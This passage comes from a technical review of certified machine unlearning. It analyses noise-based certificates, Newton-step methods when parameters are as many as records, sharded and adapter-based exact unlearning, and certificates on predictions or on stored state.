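At ε = 30, the lowest accuracy was between 13% and 25%, but final accuracy was at least 88.4%. Each of these runs took between 91 and 109 seconds, most of it spent on ordinary fine-tuning.

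Right after the noisy steps, this network's accuracy was about 40%, four times what guessing among ten classes would give. So it retained some useful information, unlike the small networks of Koloskova and colleagues, whose original weights almost disappeared.

### What explains the improvement?

Dolgova and Stich attribute the improvement to the shorter noise vector in each step. The table does not support this well. With 32 blocks, the noise in each step is a quarter as long as with two, but the lowest accuracy is no higher. The differences between rows are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached ten percentage points for some settings.

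The total length of the gradient steps does not explain it either. Each block's weights can move by at most TγC₁/√k, where γ is the learning rate. The k blocks' moves are orthogonal, so their combined length is at most TγC₁, the same limit as in the standard method.

The order of events does change, because the program computes the gradients for later blocks after it has added noise to earlier ones. Later steps can therefore partly compensate for the damage from that noise. Two blocks are enough for some compensation, which would fit the results in the table.

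However, compensation seems too weak to explain the MNIST result. For that experiment's settings at ε = 75, the paper's formula gives a σ of about 0.5 in every weight, while the initial weights in the network's first layer are typically about 0.02 in size. If both methods used that σ, both networks were almost entirely noise before the final fine-tuning, and it is unclear why one then reached 88% and the other 14%. Measuring the accumulated noise in both networks and fine-tuning them for the same number of steps would show whether the comparison is fair.

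### A distance estimated from ten pairs of models

The certificates in these experiments also depend on Δ(ρ), a distance that Dolgova and Stich estimated from ten paired training runs instead of using the worst case. The true distance should exceed this estimate with probability at most ρ. In one run of each pair, retained examples replace the deleted ones so that the batches still line up.

Ten pairs are too few to support a small ρ. If the owner uses the largest of ten independently measured distances and assumes nothing more about how distances vary, the owner can be 95% confident only that a new pair will exceed it less than about 26% of the time. Reaching ρ = 0.00001 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 pairs. The guarantee may fail whenever the true distance is larger than the estimate, so without the condition that it isn't, δ becomes roughly δ + ρ. Reporting δ = 0.00001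 would therefore greatly overstate the certainty that ten pairs can provide.

The estimate also depends on what people delete. For the MNIST network, the chosen distance was 0.5 for a random tenth of the data but 3 for a whole class. For ViT-Tiny, the distances were 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. Real requests may resemble neither case, since people who delete their data at the same time may have something in common.

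If the estimate was too low, the recalculated ε can be much larger. In the analysis by Dolgova and Stich, the quantity

√(ε + ln(1/δ)) − √(ln(1/δ))

grows in proportion to the distance. At δ = 0.00001, doubling the distance therefore raises ε from 50 to about 140. A sixfold increase, like that between the two kinds of deletion on MNIST, raises it from 30 to about 460. Overestimating the distance by up to about 30% did little harm to ViT-Tiny's final accuracy, so the owner can afford some margin for error, but not a factor of six.

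The distance varies even more between networks. For ResNet-18 it was 50, 200 times the distance for ViT-Tiny under random deletion. One plausible reason is that both ViT-Tiny models in each pair started from the same publicly pretrained weights and were only fine-tuned, while ResNet-18 trained for 182 epochs with a high learning rate. Hiding a distance of 50 in one step at ε = 1 would require adding noise with σ of about 187 to every weight, far more than any ordinary network could tolerate.

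Owners can reduce the distance between the two models by changing how they train. On MNIST, a different learning rate noticeably changed this distance even when final accuracy was similar. In several runs, accuracy was high while the models were still close together, so Dolgova and Stich suggest starting unlearning from an earlier checkpoint.

The estimate takes a lot of computation, because ten pairs require up to 20 full training runs. At the times measured for ResNet-18, the method would take less total time than retraining only after about 20 deletion requests. The owner must also repeat the estimate if the kind of deletion changes substantially.

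### Noise shaped to the loss

Another approach adds noise in all d directions, but less in those where it would do more harm. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) develops such a method for linear models. The method takes several Newton-style steps towards the best weights for the retain set, then adds anisotropic noise (noise whose size depends on direction) once.

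The shape of the noise comes from the matrix

B = a₁a₁ᵀ + … + a_na_nᵀ,

where a₁ to a_n are the feature vectors of the retained records. For any change v in the weights, vᵀBv is the total squared change in the model's linear predictions on those records. The method draws the noise from a normal distribution with covariance σ²B⁻¹, so it adds little noise along directions that strongly affect predictions and more along the others. The unlearned model and the reference model share the same retain set, so both can use the same B.

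Let r be a proven limit on the distance between the weights after the last step and the best weights, with distances measured through B. For ε below 1 and a small δ, the certificate requires

σ = 2r · √(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

After adding the noise, the expected distance from the best weights is at most

√(r² + σ²d).

The error bound therefore still depends on the parameter count, d. With ε close to 1, δ = 0.00001 and a million parameters, the final distance can be about 9,900 times r. The method compensates by making r extremely small before adding noise. Newton-style steps do this efficiently, and Doikov and Koloskova prove that d affects the number of steps only through a logarithm. With a standard penalty on squared weights, going from a million to a billion parameters adds only about 3.5 to that logarithm.

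The number of steps depends more on how much data the owner deletes and how well the model predicts that data. If the model predicts the deleted records well, removing them hardly moves the best weights. The number of steps also depends on how far the loss is from a quadratic function. The theorem covers losses whose curvature changes gradually relative to its size, including those used in linear, logistic and exponential regression.

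Shaping the noise helps more when the data vary more unevenly across directions. If the remaining error could lie along the direction in which the retained data vary least, noise of equal size in every direction would change predictions more than shaped noise would. The factor is the square root of the ratio of B's average eigenvalue to its smallest. It is at most about 10 for the MNIST data that Heinzler and colleagues reduced to 50 dimensions, and at most about 1.6 for their 15-dimensional version.

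Two requirements make the method impractical for large networks. It needs the inverse of B, which exists only if the retained records vary in every direction, and that takes at least d records. It also needs to store B and the matrix of curvatures, which have d² entries each, far too many for a model with a billion parameters. For non-linear models, Doikov and Koloskova suggest replacing B with the Hessian at the starting weights, but their convergence proof does not cover those models, so the owner has no proven limit r and can't tell how much noise is enough.

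### Tests on language models

Noise-based unlearning of language models mostly starts with private training. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with differential privacy, then fine-tunes it on the retained data when a deletion request arrives. The fine-tuning does not use the forget set, so it is post-processing and does not weaken the protection from the private stage. Because the noise is added before any deletion request, the method still has the drawbacks of private training. Under group privacy, the protection also weakens as the forget set grows.

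Al Mahmud and colleagues consider an ε above 10 too weak to protect data. The ViT-Tiny and ResNet-18 results for block-wise noisy fine-tuning have ε values from 30 to 165,000, so none would count as adequate protection by that standard.

If noise is added to the training data, the amount needed depends on the number of values in a record, not the number of parameters in the network. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) takes this approach and then fine-tunes the model on retained data. But the noise has to hide each record separately, before any averaging. If every record is scaled to a vector of length 1, Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would be about 400 times as long as the vector for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values. For a table row with ten values, it would still be about 24 times as long.

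The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) names the loss of usefulness caused by noise as the main limitation of methods based on differential privacy, particularly for language models trained on large and varied text collections. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests differential privacy as one of three defences against an attack on unlearned models, using Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The experiment measures resistance to the attack and does not certify that the model has forgotten anything.

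No published experiment appears to have certified the deletion of training text from an ordinarily trained language model by adding noise to its weights. For networks of any kind, the largest number of weights to receive certified noise after ordinary training appears to be about 11 million, in the ResNet-18 experiments at ε = 165,000. At ε = 30, the largest number is about 5.5 million, in ViT-Tiny, and that certificate is conditional on the estimated distance. For experiments on whole networks that aimed at ε = 1, the largest number is about 20,000, and some of their listed noise levels correspond to an ε closer to 7.

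Private training has been applied to much larger models. VaultGemma was trained with noise in all of its 1 billion parameters. Its privacy guarantee also serves as an unlearning certificate for any single training sequence, with no change to the model.

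## Do the guarantees hold when parameters are as many as training examples?

The formula of Sekhari and colleagues allows about 31,600 deletions from a model with a million parameters and a million records. It assumes that the bounds on the loss function's slope and curvature are constant. These bounds can't all stay constant if the number of parameters grows together with the number of records, and the formula then gives no guarantee. Newer theorems solve much of this problem for convex models, but they allow far fewer deletions at once.

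Statisticians call this setting the proportional regime, in which the number of records n and the number of parameters d both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed. Classical theory keeps d fixed as n grows, so the estimated weights become more accurate. In the proportional regime, adding records also adds weights to estimate, so the typical error in a single weight never falls to zero.

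### Constants that change with size

In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) traced the problem in generalized linear models with a penalty on large weights. Each feature vector has length about 1, and each true weight has size about 1. The vector of d weights is therefore about √d long, and a typical prediction has size about 1 however large the model is.

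The earlier bound on the error of one Newton step, M·G²·m²/(2λ³(n − m)²), requires the loss on every record to curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction. But the loss on one record depends on a single prediction, so it curves only along that record's feature vector. In all other directions, the curvature comes from the record's 1/n share of the penalty. This makes λ about 1/n and multiplies the bound by about n³. For one deletion from a million records, with G = M = 1, the bound is about 500,000, while the norm of the whole weight vector is only about 1,000.

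Heinzler and colleagues measure the curvature of all the retained data together, but this doesn't help, because the smallest curvature is at most 1/d, which is also of order 1/n. If the feature vectors grow to length √d, the curvature can stay constant, but then G grows as √d and M as d^(3/2). A penalty that grows with n would also restore the curvature, but it would outweigh the data and push every weight towards zero.

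*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows the same conflict in linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, where the squared error also has no finite slope limit G. Both groups therefore replace limits that hold for every possible dataset with limits that hold for almost every dataset drawn from an assumed distribution.

Excess risk is also a poor measure in this regime. In linear regression, it stays above some positive constant as n grows, even with exact retraining. The threshold of 0.01 in the definition of deletion capacity may then be impossible to meet even before any deletion. Zou and colleagues instead compare the losses of the unlearned and retrained models on a new record, and ask whether the average difference goes to zero.

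### Why one Newton step seemed too few

Zou and colleagues' certificate limits the probability ratio to e^ε for every outcome, with no δ. It covers every request to delete up to m records, but only for typical datasets. The probability of drawing a dataset for which the certificate fails is at most φ, which tends to zero as n grows. Unlike δ, which concerns the random noise, φ concerns the draw of the data.

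The method meets this certificate by adding a form of Laplace noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. If the model has d parameters and the updated and retrained weights are a distance r apart, this noise has length about d·r/ε. Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/ε in each coordinate has length only about √d·r/ε. Since each new input has length 1, noise in a random direction changes a prediction by about the noise's length divided by √d.

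After t Newton steps, r is at most about (m³/n)^(2^(t−2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The table applies this to one deletion with a million records, a million parameters and ε = 1.

| Newton steps | Distance left, r | Length of Laplace noise | Change in a prediction | Length of Gaussian noise | Change in a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

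After one step, Laplace noise changes a typical prediction by as much as the prediction itself. Larger models and datasets do not reduce this effect, because r shrinks as 1/√n while the noise needs an extra factor of √d. A second step solves the problem. Larger requests need more steps, and the number t must exceed

1 + log₂((1 + α)/(1 − 3α)), where α = log(m + 1)/log n.

With a million records, two steps are enough for up to 6 deletions, but 10 deletions need three steps and 50 need five. The theorem covers only requests to delete well under n^(1/3) records, which is 100 here.

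The argument that one step is too few is partly empirical. Zou and colleagues proved that Laplace noise must be scaled to the distance r, but they did not rule out an r smaller than their bound. In simulations of logistic regression with a fixed ratio of records to parameters, the distance fell as 1/√d after one step, as the bound predicts, and as 1/d^(3/2) after two steps, faster than the bound. Zou and colleagues also set the noise in these experiments by measuring distances to retrained models, which an owner trying to avoid retraining would not have.

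### Certification as a hypothesis test

Pandey and colleagues kept the single Newton step and changed the certificate. They imagine an observer who receives a set of weights and must decide whether it came from the reference procedure or from unlearning. The observer can raise a false alarm, by calling a reference model unlearned, or miss an unlearned model. For any permitted false-alarm rate a, a trade-off function gives the lowest miss rate any test can achieve. If the reference procedure and unlearning produce identical distributions of weights, that rate is 1 − a.

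Their standard, Gaussian certifiability, requires a miss rate of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

for every a, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. An observer would face this miss rate when seeing a single number and deciding whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 1, an observer who accepts 5% false alarms misses at least 74% of unlearned models. As with Zou and colleagues, the guarantee covers only typical datasets.

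Gaussian noise meets this standard exactly when σ = r/μ, for any number of parameters. One Newton step is then accurate enough, because the noise's effect on predictions shrinks as 1/√n.

The two certificates lead to different answers because they treat rare outcomes differently. Gaussian certifiability allows large probability ratios if they are rare enough, while the strict limit of e^ε must hold even when the Laplace noise points straight along the difference between the two models. In a million dimensions (d = 10⁶), random noise is almost always nearly at right angles to that difference, and the logarithm of the probability ratio is then only about ε/√d, or 0.001 at ε = 1. Nearly all the extra noise is therefore needed only for an alignment that almost never happens.

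An ordinary certificate with a small positive δ also allows rare large ratios, so one Newton step should be enough under that definition too. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved this for similar models in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*. The normal curve is therefore convenient but not essential. Regehr and colleagues found that a positive δ barely improves the best possible accuracy of unlearning. That is consistent with this result, because they allow unlimited computation, while here δ saves a Newton step.

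Pandey and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise in logistic regression with 500 to 5,000 parameters and an equal number of records. They deleted 1, 5 or 10 records and used one Newton step. As the number of parameters, d, grew, the difference in loss compared with retraining stayed level with Laplace noise and fell roughly as 1/√d with Gaussian noise.

The comparison favours Gaussian noise because it sets ε for the Laplace noise and μ for the Gaussian noise to the same value, 0.75. Pandey and colleagues write both as ε. Under Balle and Wang's exact condition, μ = 0.75 corresponds to an ε of about 3.1 at δ = 0.00001. Lowering that ε to 0.75 would take about 3.6 times as much Gaussian noise. The main finding would still hold, because the Gaussian noise vector would be about a ninth as long as the Laplace one at 1,000 parameters and about a twentieth as long at 5,000.

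### How many records one request can remove

In the theorem of Pandey and colleagues, the difference in loss from retraining is at most about m²/√n, multiplied by a power of log n. It goes to zero only if

m = o(n^(1/4)/polylog n),

which means that m must grow more slowly than n^(1/4) divided by a power of log n. For a million records, n^(1/4) is about 32, and for a billion it is about 178. Both are far below the earlier figure of 31,600, although that figure used a different measure of accuracy.

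The proof covers deletions only up to this limit, but the method may work for more. In simulations with 5 to 50 deletions, the difference in loss grew roughly as m^1.4 instead of m². If it grew as m^1.5 in general, m could approach n^(1/3), or 100 for a million records. Both limits are far below a tenth of the data, the share that Koloskova and colleagues deleted from neural networks.

### Errors across a series of requests

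Deletion requests usually arrive one after another, and errors could build up if the owner starts each update from the previous approximate model. Shang and colleagues analysed up to c·n single deletions, for any fixed fraction c below 1, in models with fewer parameters than records.

They found that errors do not accumulate if the owner can keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the current model. Let e be that copy's distance from the exactly retrained model before the next request. After one Newton step for that request, the new distance is at most

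c₁ + c₂·e + c₃·e².

Apart from logarithmic factors, c₁ and c₂ are about 1/√n and c₃ is constant. With a million records, an inherited error of 0.001 adds only about 0.000002 to the new error, which is again about 0.001. Each Newton step removes almost all of the inherited error, so the total error stays roughly constant over hundreds of thousands of requests.

The factor of √d appears when the owner may keep only the published model. Each update then starts from weights that contain the last release's noise, which has a length of about σ√d. If σ is about 1/√n, that length stays constant as d and n grow in proportion, so one Newton step can't reduce the error enough and the owner has to take more.

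Certifying a whole series of T releases, rather than each one separately, also requires more noise, because an observer could otherwise average much of it away by combining many releases. For the same error in the weights, σ must be √T times as large. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and assumes the number of requests is proportional to n.

| What the owner keeps | What the certificate covers | Newton steps | σ | Length of the noise | Added risk |
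|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished model | Each release | 1 | 1/√n | constant | 1/n |
| Unpublished model | The whole series | 2 | 1/√n | constant | 1/n |
| Published model only | Each release | 2 | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n^(3/2) |
| Published model only | The whole series | 3 | 1/√n | constant | 1/n |

Even noise of constant length barely changes any single prediction. Shang and colleagues also proved that, with these noise levels and update rules, the step counts can't be reduced in the worst case.

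These step counts hold only with high probability, so two safeguards protect the certificate when an update needs more steps. Before each release, the owner checks the gradient of the retain-set loss. In a strongly convex model, a small gradient proves that the weights are close to the retrained ones. If the gradient is still too large after the permitted Newton steps, the owner continues with ordinary gradient descent until it passes. Unusual data or unlucky noise can therefore slow an update but can't invalidate the certificate, provided that the loss and penalty meet the assumptions.

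The method also avoids storing the Hessian's d² entries. It finds each Newton step by the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of the Hessian with vectors. The owner still has to keep the retained data to compute these products.

Shang and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with 1,200 records, 300 parameters and 300 deletions, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. The owner kept only the published model. When the certificate covered the whole series of deletions, two versions of gradient descent needed 125 and 132 times as many arithmetic operations as the Newton method. Of 3,000 deletions across ten runs, 14 required falling back to gradient descent.

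In another experiment of the same size, most of the error before the 300th deletion came from the noise in the previous release. The model started about 2.8 from the retrained weights, and noise with a σ of 0.15 in each of 300 weights gives a vector about 2.6 long. The starting distance was on average 3,347 times what the certificate allows. The first Newton step reduced this to 139 times the limit, and the final distance was 0.028 times the limit.

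The theorem requires Gaussian features and an order of deletions fixed in advance. It does not cover the problem Chourasia and Shah described, in which people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. The certificate also covers only the released weights. An observer who can see how long an update took might infer from the delay that a deletion needed the fallback.

### Private regression in the same regime

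Private training has a similar problem with constants. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, point out that standard error bounds are uninformative when the number of parameters, d, is proportional to the number of training examples, n. The bounds then guarantee only that the error is below some unspecified constant, which a model with all its weights at zero also achieves. They therefore calculated the constants for several private versions of linear and logistic regression.

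For output perturbation with a noise level of ν, the average squared error per weight is the non-private error plus ν². The guarantee does not weaken as n and d grow, but the added error does not shrink. Suppose the slope limit and the strength of the penalty are both 1, so that one record can move the weights by at most 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ν is about 3.73 and privacy adds about 14 to the squared error, whereas setting every weight to zero gives a total error of only about 1. Unlearning with one Newton step and a million records needs a σ of about 0.004 for the same ε and δ, before logarithmic factors, which adds about 0.00001 to the squared error.

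Dwork and colleagues also studied objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term of strength ν to the loss before training. For nearly squared loss and a vanishing penalty, the privacy noise adds

ν² · (d/n)² / (1 − d/n)³

to the error when d is smaller than n. This is 2ν² when there are half as many parameters as records, and 810ν² when there are nine-tenths as many. Once d exceeds n, the error becomes infinite for any positive ν. A fixed penalty keeps it finite by supplying curvature in directions that the data do not cover. The privacy guarantee also needs that penalty, because it weakens without limit as the penalty vanishes.

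### From convex models to networks

Having more parameters than training examples does not by itself rule out certified unlearning. The theorems of Zou, Pandey and their colleagues allow any fixed ratio of parameters to examples, because the penalty supplies the missing curvature. ViT-Tiny has about 110 parameters for each CIFAR-10 training image, and ResNet-18 has about 220. But the theorems assume that the numbers of parameters and examples grow together, so they do not cover a ratio that keeps rising.

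Non-convexity is a larger obstacle. Pandey and colleagues expect their proof to extend to some non-convex losses, perhaps with a stricter limit on deletions. The minimum for the retained data would have to lie in the same valley of the loss as the original minimum, and the loss would have to curve upwards in every direction throughout that valley. They have not verified either condition for transformers or other common networks.

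Even these conditions might not be enough, because retraining from scratch could end in another valley, far from the unlearned weights. A proof would have to show that training usually reaches the same valley with and without the forget set, or use a different reference procedure. Shang and colleagues' gradient check would fail too, since a non-convex loss can have a zero gradient at many points far from the retrained weights.

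*High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 review of open problems by Maleki, Sen and colleagues, describes work on the non-convex, high-dimensional case as barely begun and the fundamental limits of unlearning as largely unknown. Maleki is also an author of all three unlearning papers on the proportional regime, so the positive results come from overlapping groups of researchers.

A useful first extension would be a theorem for a two-layer network in which both layers are trained and d/n stays fixed. It would have to establish that training still ends in the same basin of the loss after a few records are deleted, and that the distance to the retrained weights after a fixed number of Newton steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

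To look for a counterexample, researchers could train pairs of networks with and without one record, using the same initial weights and data order, and apply one Newton step to the network that had seen the record. They would then repeat this with larger networks and datasets, keeping the ratio of parameters to examples fixed. In the convex theory, the distance remaining between the two networks halves, apart from logarithmic factors, each time n and d both grow fourfold. If that distance stayed the same in ordinary networks, the one-step result would not carry over to them, although another unlearning method might still work. A second series could increase d while holding n fixed, to test networks whose parameters increasingly outnumber their examples.

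## Is a certificate on the weights what large models need?

The noise added to certify unlearning harms a model because it must mask the deleted data's influence on every weight. Some researchers avoid this noise by training a model in separable parts, or by certifying something other than the weights. Others question whether unlearning should aim to produce a model close to one retrained without the deleted data, especially when the purpose is to remove dangerous knowledge rather than personal records.

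### Retraining only one part

Bounded influence is not enough for Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. They argue that every record still contributes a little to a differentially private model, while a person who asks for deletion wants no contribution at all. Their alternative is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which uses no noise:

1. Split the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
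2. Train a separate model on each shard. Divide the shard into slices, add them one at a time during training, and save the weights before adding each slice.
3. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
4. When someone deletes a record, reload the checkpoint saved before that record's slice and retrain that one model on what remains of the shard.

The other models were never trained on the record, so they stay as they are. The guarantee is exact for any kind of network, regardless of parameter count.

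The saving depends on how many shards the requests hit. The table shows results for 20 shards of 50 slices each. The third column is the number of shards that randomly placed requests would hit on average.

| Dataset | Requests | Shards hit | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
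| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (top-5) |

At 60 requests, about 19 of the 20 shards would need at least some retraining. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only with fewer than three requests per shard. The saved checkpoints still help beyond that point.

Accuracy falls because each model sees only a twentieth of the data, which for ImageNet means roughly 60 photographs per class. Starting from a pretrained network reduces the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the owner also has to store about 1,000 checkpoints, or 4 terabytes for models with a billion parameters, and run 20 models for every prediction.

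According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), exact unlearning by sharding also requires that deletion requests not depend on what the owner has published. The split into shards is random, but published models can reveal something about it. If people use that information to choose what to delete, the remaining records are no longer split randomly, as they would be after retraining from scratch. The paper restores a guarantee for such requests by drawing the shards independently of one another.

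### Switching off adapters

Retraining even one part of a model can interrupt a service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S³T, which avoids most of this retraining by using low-rank adapters. S³T keeps the shards but freezes a pretrained model in each and trains the adapters one after another, starting at the last layer. The first adapter trains on slice 1, the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on.

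If someone deletes a record from slice 3, the owner switches off the third adapter and all those trained after it. The first two stay on because they never depended on slice 3. This takes no retraining, and a single set of weights replaces the series of checkpoints that SISA stores for each shard. However, the model also loses what it learned from the rest of slice 3 and from all later slices.

A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the owner trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still works with slices 2, 3 and 4. If there is then a deletion from slice 2, the third copy still works with slices 3 and 4. The owner starts again only when no shard has a working copy left.

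Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that keeping more copies than slices does not postpone that moment. A copy becomes useless when a request hits its first slice, so finding the expected lifetime is a version of the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to see every item. With five shards of four slices, S³T should last about 72 random requests. SISA should last about 46 if the owner falls back on old checkpoints instead of retraining, and in the paper's test it ran out of working models after about 40.

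These lifetimes depend on the number of slices and barely on the number of records. To last 10,000 requests, S³T would need about 1,300 slices. Each slice needs at least one adapted layer, so a model with 32 layers would need at least 41 shards. Accuracy would also decline well before the last copy failed.

The layer-by-layer training itself reduces accuracy only slightly. After fine-tuning on instructions this way, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 51.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.5% before any fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version lost more on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scoring 43.0% compared with 46.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, processing 1,000 requests was 2.8 times faster than with SISA and 25 times faster than retraining after each request. These speedups don't count the training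 of several copies before the first request arrives.

S³T works on models hundreds of times larger than any for which unlearning has been certified by adding noise after ordinary training. But like other methods that freeze a pretrained model, it can unlearn only the fine-tuning data.

### Certifying predictions

Deleting a record may leave most of a model's answers unchanged. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, try to prove this for individual predictions. During training, their method keeps an interval for each weight, containing every value the weight could have reached with up to n records missing.

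Suppose n is 1 and a batch has four records, whose gradients for one weight are 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average gradient is 2. Leaving out the −1 raises it to 3, and leaving out the 5 lowers it to 1, so the gradient after any single deletion lies between 1 and 3. At the next step, the program must also allow for every value the weights could take within their current intervals, which tends to widen the intervals further.

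After training, the program calculates the range of each class's score over all weights in the intervals. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, no permitted deletion can change the prediction. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that an owner could keep the model online without retraining while the number of deletion requests stays below n and every query passes this check. The proof assumes that retraining would use the same initial weights, data order and settings.

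The method adds no noise, and with simple intervals, training usually takes less than twice as long. Size still matters because the intervals allow every weight to take its worst value at once. For an input vector of length 1 with 1,024 equal values, an output can shift by up to 0.32 if each weight can vary by 0.01 in either direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight would typically shift it by only 0.01. In Sosnin and colleagues' tests on household electricity use, wider and deeper networks got weaker guarantees.

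More exact calculations are possible only for very small models. On a model with ten parameters and 128 training records, an exact method reduced the total width of the intervals from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds. That test covered a single wrong label. Sosnin and colleagues demonstrated the interval method for deletions on a logistic regression with 3,000 two-dimensional points. Their larger experiments cover altered or replaced data, and in the image networks only the final dense layers were trained on that data.

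A certified prediction also protects less than a certified model. The weights still carry the deleted record's influence, so anyone who obtains them can look for it. The predicted class can stay the same while the model's confidence changes, and many attacks that identify training records rely on confidence. The method therefore suits an owner who keeps the weights secret and publishes only labels.

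### What the system stores

The usual definition of unlearning protects a deleted record even from an observer who has the whole retain set and can repeat the training. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, consider this observer unrealistic if the system has not kept all that data. Their definition instead protects against an observer who sees only what the system stores.

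Let I(S, U) be everything in storage after training on dataset S and deleting U, including the model and any saved records. The definition requires a subset S′ of S, fixed before anyone knows the requests, such that for every U and every set F of possible stored states

Pr(I(S, U) ∈ F) ≤ e^ε · Pr(I(S′∖U, ∅) ∈ F) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If S′ must be the whole of S, this is at least as strict as the usual definition.

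For example, an owner picks 1,000 of a million records at random, trains on them and discards the rest. When someone whose record was picked asks for deletion, the owner retrains on the other 999. Requests from anyone else require no work. This method fails the usual definition, because rerunning the whole procedure would draw a new set of 1,000, but it satisfies the system-aware definition exactly, with the 1,000 records as S′.

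Lu and colleagues use the same idea for linear classifiers, with an algorithm that selects which records to learn from. The storage it needs grows more slowly than the dataset. They cite a proof that, for such classifiers, exact unlearning in the usual sense requires storing the entire dataset. They also extend the method to more general classes of models.

They argue that S′∖U can reveal no more about the deleted records than the full retain set does. In their proof, they overlook that a deleted record can affect which other records the system selects. This can happen with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the records nearest the boundary between two classes. If one class has a record at −1 on a line and the other has records at 1 and 2, the system stores −1 and 1, and both remain after the owner of the record at 2 deletes it. If the deleted record was at 0.5 instead,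 the system stored −1 and 0.5, and only −1 remains. The retain set is the same in both cases, but the remaining stored records reveal whether the deleted one was at 2 or 0.5.

The main obstacle for large networks is that ordinary training uses every record, so there is no small S′. An owner could train on a small subset and accept lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues also describe a compromise for regularized models that mixes in a share γ of a model trained on all the data and hides that share with noise proportional to γ. The problem of adding noise to many weights therefore returns as γ grows.

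### Does size alone make unlearning harder?

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) describes a difficulty that can arise in large models and is unrelated to noise. A model with more parameters than it needs may already fit the retain set perfectly. The gradients on that data are then zero, so fine-tuning on it does not change the model.

A linear model with two weights shows the problem. The retained record has features (1, 0), the deleted one has (0, 1), and the correct output for both is 1. Training on both gives the weights (1, 1). At these weights the error on the retained record is zero, so its gradient is also zero and doesn't change the second weight, even though that weight came entirely from the deleted record.

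Block and colleagues therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data. If simplicity means the shortest weight vector, the target in the example is (1, 0). Their algorithm searches for the target by reducing complexity while moving the weights only at right angles to the gradients of the model's outputs on the retained data. In the example, it can change only the second weight, which it shrinks to zero. In neural networks, these gradients change as the weights move, so the restriction preserves the fit only approximately.

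Extra parameters can also make unlearning easier. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) applied five uncertified unlearning methods to image networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at 21 widths each. In 64,656 unlearning runs, they removed between 200 and 1,000 training images and tuned every method separately for each width.

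The experiments tested privacy by having an attacker use the model's loss to distinguish deleted images from test images. They tested bias removal by checking whether the model stopped predicting the deleted images' labels. Networks wide enough to fit their training data almost perfectly usually did best on both measures, with a reasonable drop in test accuracy. Some narrow networks also scored well on privacy, but mainly because they had memorized little in the first place.

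To see why width helped, Alon and Dar compared each network's predictions before and after unlearning on 300 planes through the space of possible images. Wide networks usually changed their predictions near the deleted images and kept them elsewhere. The exception was a method that never uses the deleted images and instead fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. This method failed at bias removal in wide networks.

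This exception fits the problem that Block and colleagues describe. A wide network has many weight settings that fit the retained data, and some of them lack the deleted images' influence. A method may not find those settings from the retained data alone, but it can if it also uses the deleted images or a suitable measure of complexity.

So the accuracy that noisy fine-tuning loses in larger networks does not show that large networks are inherently hard to edit. Alon and Dar's results also do not show that the wide networks matched retrained ones. They tuned for privacy by minimizing the gap in average loss between deleted and held-out images, which is close to what their attack measures. Their bias measure improves with every error on a deleted image, even if a retrained network would classify that image correctly. The widest networks were also ordinary ResNets, far smaller than current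 language models.

### Removing records and removing knowledge

Even a perfect certificate may be useless if the owner's concern is what the model can do. Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for two goals. "Untraining" removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. "Unlearning", in their sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only some examples. The reference model for unlearning is therefore one trained without any examples of that concept or behaviour, including those outside the forget set.

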